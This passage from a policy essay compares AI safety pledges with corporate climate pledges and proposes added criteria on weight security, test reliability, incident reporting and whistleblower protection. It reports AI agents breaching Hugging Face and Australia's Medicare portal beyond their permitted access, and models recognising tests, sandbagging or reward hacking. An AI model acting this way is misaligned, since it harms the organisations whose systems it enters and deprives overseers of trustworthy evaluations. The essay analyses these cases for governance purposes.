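| III: apply safeguards | Duty | Duty to follow the company's own plan | As in California |
| IV: stop if safeguards fall short | Through the code | No general duty | No general duty |
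| V: keep improving | Partly, through the code | Partly, through yearly reviews | As in California |
| VI: governance and resources | Through the code | Governance only | Governance only |
| VII: publish what was done | Mostly reports to the regulator | Duty | Duty |
| VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Through the code | Duty | Duty |

Most of the Seoul text now has some legal counterpart, which is fast progress for a pledge made in 2024. The promise to stop has made the least progress into law. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the law omits it. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban. Companies lobbied on both bills, but this does not prove that lobbying removed the bans, and Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto.

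OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state laws has some support in the climate rules. The UN group also warned about fragmented and competing regulations, which can slow the transition to net zero. It proposed a task force of regulators from different countries to make their rules consistent while each country kept legislating. A company that followed this advice would support a good state law now and ask for a national one to replace it later.

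On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). This is a step towards meeting the UN rule that a company should name the policies it needs. The call came after the Future of Life Institute had finished collecting evidence, in early June, for its critical verdict. Its value depends on what the rules contain. National rules that included a duty to stop would go further than any American state's law, but weaker rules that overrode state laws would leave developers with fewer duties than they have today.

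The companies' statements about pausing are much less specific. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would take part only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. Unlike the steelmaker's carbon price, they are not detailed enough for a legislator to turn into a bill.

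Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative in place. California's approach makes this worse, because the state enforces whatever a company has written in its own framework. If a company removes a promise from that framework, it no longer has a legal duty to keep it. A carbon tax avoids this problem because a company owes the same tax whether or not it has pledged to reach net zero.

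## Whether the criteria made climate pledges more reliable

Using climate criteria to judge AI pledges assumes that companies are more likely to keep a pledge that meets them. No published study appears to have tested this for the full set of criteria. The UN group wrote them only in 2022, few companies meet them, and most of the targets they apply to are not yet due. The available evidence covers older pledges and individual criteria. It strongly supports reporting outcomes, but only weakly supports the claim that a better-designed pledge leads a company to cut its emissions further.

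### How many pledges meet the criteria

Net Zero Tracker scores corporate pledges on seven minimum criteria drawn from the UN group, the ISO guidelines and Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign. A company must have formally adopted its target, set a net-zero year no later than 2050, set an interim target, published a plan and reported its progress annually. The target must cover all greenhouse gases, and the company must be clear about its use of carbon credits.

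Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) reports that 11% (about 137) of the 1,246 listed companies with net-zero targets meet all seven criteria, up from 5% in 2024 and 7% in 2025.

Few companies may meet all seven criteria even if most companies meet each one. If every company had a 73% chance of meeting any one criterion, independently of the others, only 0.73⁷, or 11%, would meet all seven. In practice, some criteria are much harder to meet than others. In 2025, Net Zero Tracker found that companies did relatively well on interim targets, plans and annual reports. They did worse on the substance of their pledges, many of which covered only carbon dioxide or part of the value chain, or did not explain how the company would use credits.

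The 11% figure also overstates compliance with the full UN recommendations, because the seven criteria leave out lobbying, independent verification and the phase-out of fossil fuels. The UN High-Level Expert Group's 2024 follow-up listed the phase-out among the gaps in voluntary pledges.

Still, the criteria may be influencing what companies write. Among companies with targets, the share with an implementation plan rose from 69% to 78% between 2025 and 2026. The number of companies with targets rose by only one, so most of the improvement probably came from companies strengthening existing pledges.

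### What happened to targets that ended in 2020

Outsiders can judge a target properly only after its deadline, and 2020 was the first year in which a large number of corporate emissions targets ended. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies with targets ending that year, using data from CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. They included targets that covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. They classed a target as "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the 2021 survey.

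| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release on the outcome | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 633 (88%) met their targets. The record looks much worse when the 320 companies whose targets disappeared are included. Jiang and colleagues used companies' own emissions data to work out the results for the disappeared targets that covered absolute emissions, and found that 63% would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short in total, or 28%.

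Some companies had replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A new target may be tougher, but it also moves the deadline, and the public may never learn how the company did on the old one.

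The pandemic does not explain the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020. The missed targets were no more ambitious than the others, which is weak evidence that stricter pledges would not be missed more often.

The missed targets drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. Share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment and environmental ratings did not change significantly afterward. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets, so a company could benefit from setting a target without a significant penalty for missing it.

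The press reported the failures of three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted them in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, FedEx shares fell by 4.2% and Kraft Heinz shares by 5.8%, after adjustment for normal market movements. Shareholders of both companies submitted environmental proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues worry that companies that admit a failure may suffer more than those that hide one.

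These findings are the best evidence for the UN rule that companies report every year against a baseline. A company that has to report on its original target until the deadline cannot quietly drop it. A general disclosure law may not be enough. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met fewer of their targets, because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropping a target may harm a company under pressure less than missing it would, or that companies in countries without such laws may report their successes less accurately. Their data came from companies' own reports to CDP and excluded companies that had stopped reporting to it.

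The missing AI safety frameworks attracted more attention than the missing climate targets, but outside groups had only twenty signatories to check.

### Companies with and without pledges

Companies that make strong pledges may cut their emissions faster for reasons unrelated to the pledge, so getting other companies to make the same pledge might not produce the same cuts. A study that simply compares companies with and without strong pledges will credit the pledge with differences that existed before it.

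In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) counted how many of 13 climate management practices each company had, such as disclosing its emissions or making a board member responsible for climate policy. Within a sector, each additional practice was associated with a 2.65-percentage-point higher chance of pledging net zero the following year. A company with four more practices than a competitor was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to pledge.

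Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies that had pledged with similar ones that had not yet done so, to separate the effect of the pledge from existing differences between the companies. They matched on size, emissions, region, sector and a management score that gives more weight to difficult practices. Before matching, the companies that had pledged averaged 1.84 on this score and the others 1.21. After matching, the averages were 1.75 and 1.73. Dietz and Hastreiter then compared how emissions changed in the two groups.

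Emissions generally fell more at companies that had pledged, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Klement, in *About those net zero targets*, reads the study's charts as showing emissions about 15% lower three years after a pledge, which would be a substantial effect if it were real. Companies that pledged also made more progress on demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price. Part of this progress came in the year before the pledge, and Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that a pledge often formalises a change already under way.

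Their study includes a rare test of a single integrity criterion, whether targets cover Scope 3 emissions. Companies whose targets covered them did not generally make significantly larger cuts than companies whose targets left them out, although the estimates tended toward larger cuts. Companies with Scope 3 targets also did no better on the demanding management practices.

Outside validation of targets has a similar record. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether a company's targets are consistent with climate science. Dietz and Hastreiter report that, in recent studies of its members, companies that set such targets differed greatly from those that did not, and the average effects were limited in the short term. Older studies found that companies did better with demanding targets or targets for absolute emissions, but those studies did less to rule out the possibility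 that companies already likely to do well had chosen such targets.

A company with a validated target may still not be on track to meet it. IT-Online's *Digital companies' emission reductions lag climate commitments* (2026) summarises a UN-backed assessment of 200 digital companies. Of these, 151 had near-term targets, 114 had validated targets and 85 were on track, or 56% of those with near-term targets. Even if all 85 had validated targets, they would make up 75% of the companies with validated targets. The NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* criticises the accountability system, including SBTi validation, for rewarding ambition over action.

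The same assessment shows that emissions can rise when a pledge conflicts with a fast-growing business. Emissions from four major AI and cloud providers rose steeply between 2020 and 2024 as the companies built more infrastructure and used more energy. IT-Online puts the increase at up to 239% of the 2020 level, while The Standard's *AI boom is testing tech firms' climate pledges* describes a rise of up to 239%, which would mean emissions more than tripled. Over the same period, 14 large telecoms companies cut their emissions by 11%.

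### Pressure from banks and investors

If a pledge does not change a company's conduct by itself, its lenders and shareholders might. The evidence for this is also weak.

ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* describes research on 22 global banks that joined the SBTi and promised to align their lending with net zero. In keeping with their pledges, the banks reduced credit to companies with high emissions. Those companies then took on less debt and invested less, but the effect on emissions, which the pledges were meant to reduce, was negligible. The companies improved their image on environmental and social issues instead.

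Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, studied Climate Action 100+, the world's largest climate-related investor coalition. The coalition influenced only whether companies set targets, and only in one subgroup of the companies it engaged with. He found no evidence that it affected other companies. Investors were therefore better at getting companies to make new promises than at getting them to cut emissions, which is a reason to doubt that shareholders would enforce AI pledges.

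### Lapsed commitments and departures

Climate initiatives have sometimes enforced their own rules. The SBTi gives companies two years to turn a general commitment into a detailed target that it can validate. By 2023, it was publicly marking lapsed commitments as removed. This stopped companies from using an unfulfilled promise as evidence of progress, though it did not make any company cut its emissions.

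The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary scheme set up in 2021 to help banks align their lending and investment with net zero, closed in October 2025. By that September, a dozen North American banks had left, followed by HSBC and Barclays, Net Zero Tracker reported. HSBC and Barclays left even though the alliance had dropped its requirement to align with 1.5 °C in April.

Strict criteria were probably not the main cause of the departures. Members left as American politicians attacked climate policy and cooperation among financial companies, and loosening the rules did not stop the departures. The link to strict criteria is clearer for Shell and some other oil companies, which left an SBTi expert advisory group because they rejected standards that ruled out new fossil fuel exploration.

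The wider retreat from net-zero targets has been limited. Net Zero Tracker found in 2026 that 92% of the governments and companies it follows had kept the same or a similar target status. But a company can keep its net-zero target while weakening the steps towards it. Among the world's 50 largest listed companies, more appear to have weakened or dropped emissions targets than strengthened them, and most of the negative changes have come since 2024.

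A study of the 30 largest food and agriculture companies shows how this can happen. Between January and July 2025, their total number of climate targets barely changed, from 104 to 106, but the deadlines moved:

| Target year | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2029 | 0 | 10 |
| 2030–2034 | 6 | 10 |
| 2040–2044 | 8 | 2 |
| 2050 | 15 | 3 |

The companies lost 14 targets due before 2035 and gained 18 due between 2040 and 2050. Net Zero Tracker notes that some may have replaced unrealistic goals with achievable ones. Even so, the change makes it harder to hold today's managers to account, since most will have left before the new targets fall due.

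### Strict rules and membership

A scheme with strict rules may lose the companies it most needs to influence. If an oil company leaves, it no longer has to report to the scheme or discuss its plans with other members, and its emissions continue. The argument for strict rules is that outsiders learn nothing from membership of a loose scheme, because careless companies can join as easily as careful ones.

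Suppose 100 companies join a loose scheme and 40 of them will keep their promises. An outsider who knows only that a company is a member should give it a 40% chance of keeping its promises. The scheme then tightens its rules, and 45 companies stay, including 36 of the 40 reliable ones. A member now has an 80% chance of keeping its promises, so membership is a much better sign of reliability.

Whether the strict scheme also achieves more depends on how much it changes its members' conduct. If each member cuts its emissions by an extra 3% under the loose rules and an extra 10% under the strict ones, the strict scheme does better as long as it keeps more than 30 of every 100 members. If the loose rules have no effect, the scheme loses no emissions cuts when uncommitted members leave. The research on net-zero pledges does not show which is the case, because it is consistent with both a useful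 effect and no effect.

The case for strictness seems stronger for the Seoul commitments. Removing the eight signatories that had published no framework by December 2025 would have left twelve that had at least met the one promise with a deadline. Removal would have released the eight from a public duty, but they had not acted on it. Draft ISO 14060 has separate claims for aspirations and results, which suggests the milder remedy of keeping weak members on the list and labelling them as weak.

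### Voluntary safety schemes in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation offer precedents besides climate pledges. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) considers industry consortia key to improving safety in both sectors. It argues that voluntary industry initiatives could draw on AI companies' expertise and resources to deal with new risks.

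American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and rate its performance. The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives of other operators learn of them. A poorly rated company's managers are therefore judged by people who understand the work, which gives them a reason to improve that a public report might not. The operators also knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

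The nuclear industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. In an essay on insurance and liability, Reddy explains why a nuclear operator may otherwise spend too little on safety. If a company is worth $10 billion and an accident would cause $100 billion of damage, a measure that halves the damage saves the company nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. An insurer that charges less for safer plants gives the company a reason to act before an accident.

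Peer review also worked better when a regulator backed it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner replaced its senior leaders only after the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

In American aviation, the regulator takes part directly. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to study accident data and agree on safety measures. They aimed to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% within ten years and report that they cut it by 83%. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, so pilots can benefit from the kind of candour that may have harmed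 FedEx and Kraft Heinz.

Neither history proves that the voluntary schemes caused the improvement, because technology, training and regulation improved at the same time. But in both schemes, unlike in most climate pledges, experts with access to the operations checked what companies did, and companies that performed badly faced consequences from outside the scheme.

AI has only parts of this system. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results, but this was a single exercise, not a permanent inspection programme. METR's assessments are closer to INPO's inspections in the access they involve, though METR is an outside evaluator, not a group of peers. No insurer appears to set prices or conditions for frontier developers based on such reviews. Regulators in the EU and California have some power to penalise companies, but no American agency can shut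 down an AI model as the nuclear regulator can shut down a plant.

Copying INPO would also be harder in AI. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant learned little that could help take its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn how to build a better competing product. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they have to find their own experts, while the nuclear industry could borrow them from its plants.

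## Criteria that AI needs and climate guidance lacks

Climate criteria suit a pollutant that builds up slowly and that outsiders can measure. Severe AI risk is harder to measure and observe, it can cause harm suddenly, and some failures are permanent. A company could therefore meet every climate criterion that applies to AI and still leave out promises that matter. These differences call for four further promises, none of which is among the ten UN recommendations. The sample wording for each is a suggestion and does not come from a published standard.

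### Security levels for model weights

A company that misses an emissions target can make up for some of the damage with deeper cuts later. Climate change also does permanent harm, but one company's missed target adds little to it. A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights, and the thief avoids most of the cost of building the model. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect weights cited an estimate of $78 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

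RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system can probably stop. The second level covers sound basic practice but does not protect against insiders. The higher levels are much more demanding:

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of defence | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
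| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Except in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network |

The Level 4 speed limit works because model weights are large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would take 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice.

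A steelmaker can make up for a missed emissions cut at one plant with a larger cut at another, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. In security, however, RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap elsewhere. If a company encrypts its main copy of the weights but forgets another copy on an ordinary server, an attacker can steal the unprotected copy.

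Reaching a level does not guarantee that a company's weights are secure. Some experts RAND consulted thought that the Level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company should therefore publish how it tested its defences as well as the level it claims. Level 4 already includes tests in which the company tries to steal its own weights.

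The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers commit to protecting model weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others make no public security commitment. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders in May 2025, so it appears to require less than RAND's Level 3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserted that no company met Level 3 at the time, though outsiders can do little to check this.

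Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a government that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. RAND also counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

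RAND considered Level 5 out of reach in 2024, but a non-profit task force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The task force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the task force states that this does not imply endorsement, and the draft does not bind either company.

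The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other measures that take years to prepare, so the timing of a security promise matters as much as the level of security promised. If preparation takes two years and a capability doubles every four months, a developer has to start when its models are at 1/64 of the threshold, and waiting for a worrying test result would leave it far too little time.

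Even perfect protection of weights would leave the know-how behind AI systems exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to this know-how, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. A company cannot recall that knowledge either, and limiting data transfer rates would not stop an employee from sharing it.

The Seoul commitments partly provide for security. Signatories affirm that they invest in protection against hackers and insiders, and paragraph III mentions "robust security controls" for unreleased weights. But the text sets no security level and no point by which a company must reach it. It also has no specific rule on publishing weights. A better pledge could contain this sentence:

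> Before we train a model that we expect to reach our highest capability threshold, an outside assessor will confirm that we meet RAND's Security Level 4. We will not publish the weights of any model that reaches that threshold.

Level 4 is only an example. Experts have not agreed which capability calls for which level, so a company should explain its choice.

### Tests that a model can recognise or cheat on

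An AI model can learn during training to recognise or cheat on tests without anyone intending it. Carbon dioxide does not behave differently when someone measures it, though people can still cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen's cheating required engineers to write software that recognised official tests and ran its diesel cars' pollution controls properly only then.

These two behaviours distort test results in different ways. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, or may hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that cheats may get a high score without the skill the test is meant to measure. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack described "reward hacking", or getting a high score in ways the developer did not intend, as a common problem in training and evaluations.

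In June 2026, METR published estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. At one doubling every four months, that roughly 25-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The higher figure is especially doubtful because METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

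If a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 100 hours, the model is more than a year away from the threshold on the lower estimate and already past it on the higher one. A developer that published only one of these estimates could follow its framework exactly and still mislead people about how close the model was.

The developer should publish both estimates and act on the more dangerous one unless it can rule that one out. OpenAI did something similar when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. A poor test will sometimes make a company pay for safeguards it does not need, but that expense gives it a reason to improve its tests. Under the opposite rule, a company would benefit from vague tests because it could always choose the reassuring result.

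The cautious reading is sometimes the lower score, as when a company tests how often its safeguards block dangerous requests. If a model seems to have recognised that it was being tested, even its worst result may be too reassuring, so the company needs other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real work.

The Seoul text recommends thresholds that can be assessed, but does not mention uncertain results or unreliable tests. This criterion is therefore absent. A pledge could include:

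> We will publish the full range of our test results, explain how we counted runs in which the model cheated or seemed to recognise the test, and apply the safeguards required by the most dangerous result we cannot rule out.

### Incident reports

Yearly reporting works for emissions because a few months' delay rarely changes what anyone should do about them. But an AI agent can break into a computer system within hours, and the owner needs to know immediately. If a company reports once a year and incidents happen at random times, incidents will go unreported for six months on average.

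Several incidents in 2026 show how long disclosure can take:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, Australian time |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

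The Hugging Face dates come from several accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the period when Hugging Face's logs recorded the attack. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose model was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July. It discovered the connection when it asked for some stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

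One day is very fast, but OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Willison's timeline shows that agents first gained indirect internet access on 26 May. On 4 July, five days before the first attack recorded in Hugging Face's logs, their activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI then revoked credentials and fixed a flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

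The Medicare case was much slower. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal, read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The Australian government and OpenAI have found no evidence that it reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

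- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later.
- The agency noticed the email the next afternoon, because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public.
- The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September.
- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. He announced the breach five days later, Australian time, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

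The portal stayed online with the flaw for 88 days after the agent first used it. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI had a record of the incident but the agency did not know about it. Anyone with a similar model could have found the same way in. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive he was extremely concerned, particularly about the delay in notifying the authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

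OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed past agent activity, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's disclosure also followed Hugging Face's, by two weeks. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). At least three months therefore passed between the earliest test and public disclosure.

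California and the EU both set deadlines in days:

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns of its model's role |
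| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the company learns of its model's role |

OpenAI took almost twice as long to notify Services Australia as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident, and almost six times as long as the EU code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. This does not show that OpenAI broke either set of rules. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably falls outside this definition, and Services Australia rated its impact as low. The EU's rules may not apply to an internal model that entered an Australian server.

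Both laws also leave two practical gaps. Companies report to public authorities but have no general duty under these provisions to tell the organisation whose system their model entered. The deadlines start only when a company discovers a breach, so a company that rarely checks its records can take months to find one and still report on time. The Medicare breach was announced 97 days after it happened, and more than half of that time passed before the date by which OpenAI had recorded it.

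A useful pledge therefore needs a deadline for checking agent runs as well as a deadline for disclosing incidents. Nobody can read billions of runs by hand, but software can flag suspicious ones. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails the company already uses in production would have identified the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

Publication needs its own deadline because victims may also prefer silence. Before the announcement, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay lets the victim fix the flaw, but an open-ended veto could keep other organisations from learning that they face the same danger.

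The Seoul text contains a general promise to work towards sharing information and no promise to report incidents, so this criterion is absent. The missing sentence might read:

> Within seven days, we will check the records of every AI agent that can reach outside systems. We will notify any organisation whose systems an agent entered, within two days of finding out, and publish an account within 30 days.

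The account could leave out details that would help an attacker. Agents that are supposed to have no outside access need the same checks, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face began inside a sealed environment.

### Protection for employees who report broken pledges

A broken AI safety pledge may be visible only to a few employees. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether or not the developer has skipped a safety test, and even an evaluator with broad access sees only part of a company's work. Emissions are easier to check from outside, because a power plant has to buy fuel and instruments beyond its fence can often detect what it emits.

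Those employees may have a lot to lose. In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and later published a policy on raising concerns. The policy protects reports made inside the company and to government agencies.

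Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked this protection more closely to a safety pledge. It provided an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, banned retaliation, and committed Anthropic not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

The law is harder to change, though it covers less. SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if the employee reasonably believes that the developer has created a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update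 the person who used it each month.

An engineer outside the safety team who notices a falsified test may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal. Because Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance documents, an employee who reported only a breach of that policy could have no protection under either law.

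The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It too protects people who report legal violations more clearly than those who report breaches of voluntary commitments. Signatories in Abu Dhabi, South Korea and China employ people under other laws, so a shared promise to protect whistleblowers would help most where local protection is weakest.

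Protection for employees is absent from the Seoul commitments. They encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but paragraph VI, on internal accountability, does not mention staff who report their own company. Signatories could add:

> We will not bar current or former staff or contractors from telling a government, our board or our outside evaluators that they reasonably believe we have broken this pledge, or punish them for doing so.

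Naming the recipients addresses the concern that an employee might publish dangerous details or trade secrets. If the company also wrote the sentence into its employment contracts, staff could probably enforce it in court, whereas outsiders cannot enforce most of the Seoul text.

### Small companies and the cost of more criteria

More criteria mean more compliance work, which is a heavier burden for small companies. If the work takes ten people, that is 0.2% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees but 20% at one with 50. A long list of duties could push small developers out of the market and leave the largest companies with even more control over AI. Such a list could also produce more documents that commit companies to very little, like many of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

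Most of this burden can depend on what a company's models can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that security rules could become stricter as systems become more capable. A start-up whose model is far below any threshold for dangerous capabilities would need only basic security and a simple test to confirm that the model is still below it. Capability is a better basis for these duties than revenue, which SB 53 uses for most of its requirements, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

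The four criteria also differ greatly in how much work and money they require. Protecting employees who speak up requires little more than a promise and a reporting channel. Publishing a full range of test results costs almost nothing once the tests are done, though acting on the worst result may be expensive. Reporting incidents takes little work for a company whose agents stay out of other people's systems, although checking the records costs money.

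Security is the main difficulty, because a small company with a very capable model might not be able to afford the buildings and hardware that Level 5 may require. It could rent space in a secure data centre shared by several developers, but otherwise it would have to stay below the threshold, which would reduce competition at the frontier. The alternative is to let a company hold a dangerous model that it cannot protect, and the theft of that model would be no less harmful because the company was small.
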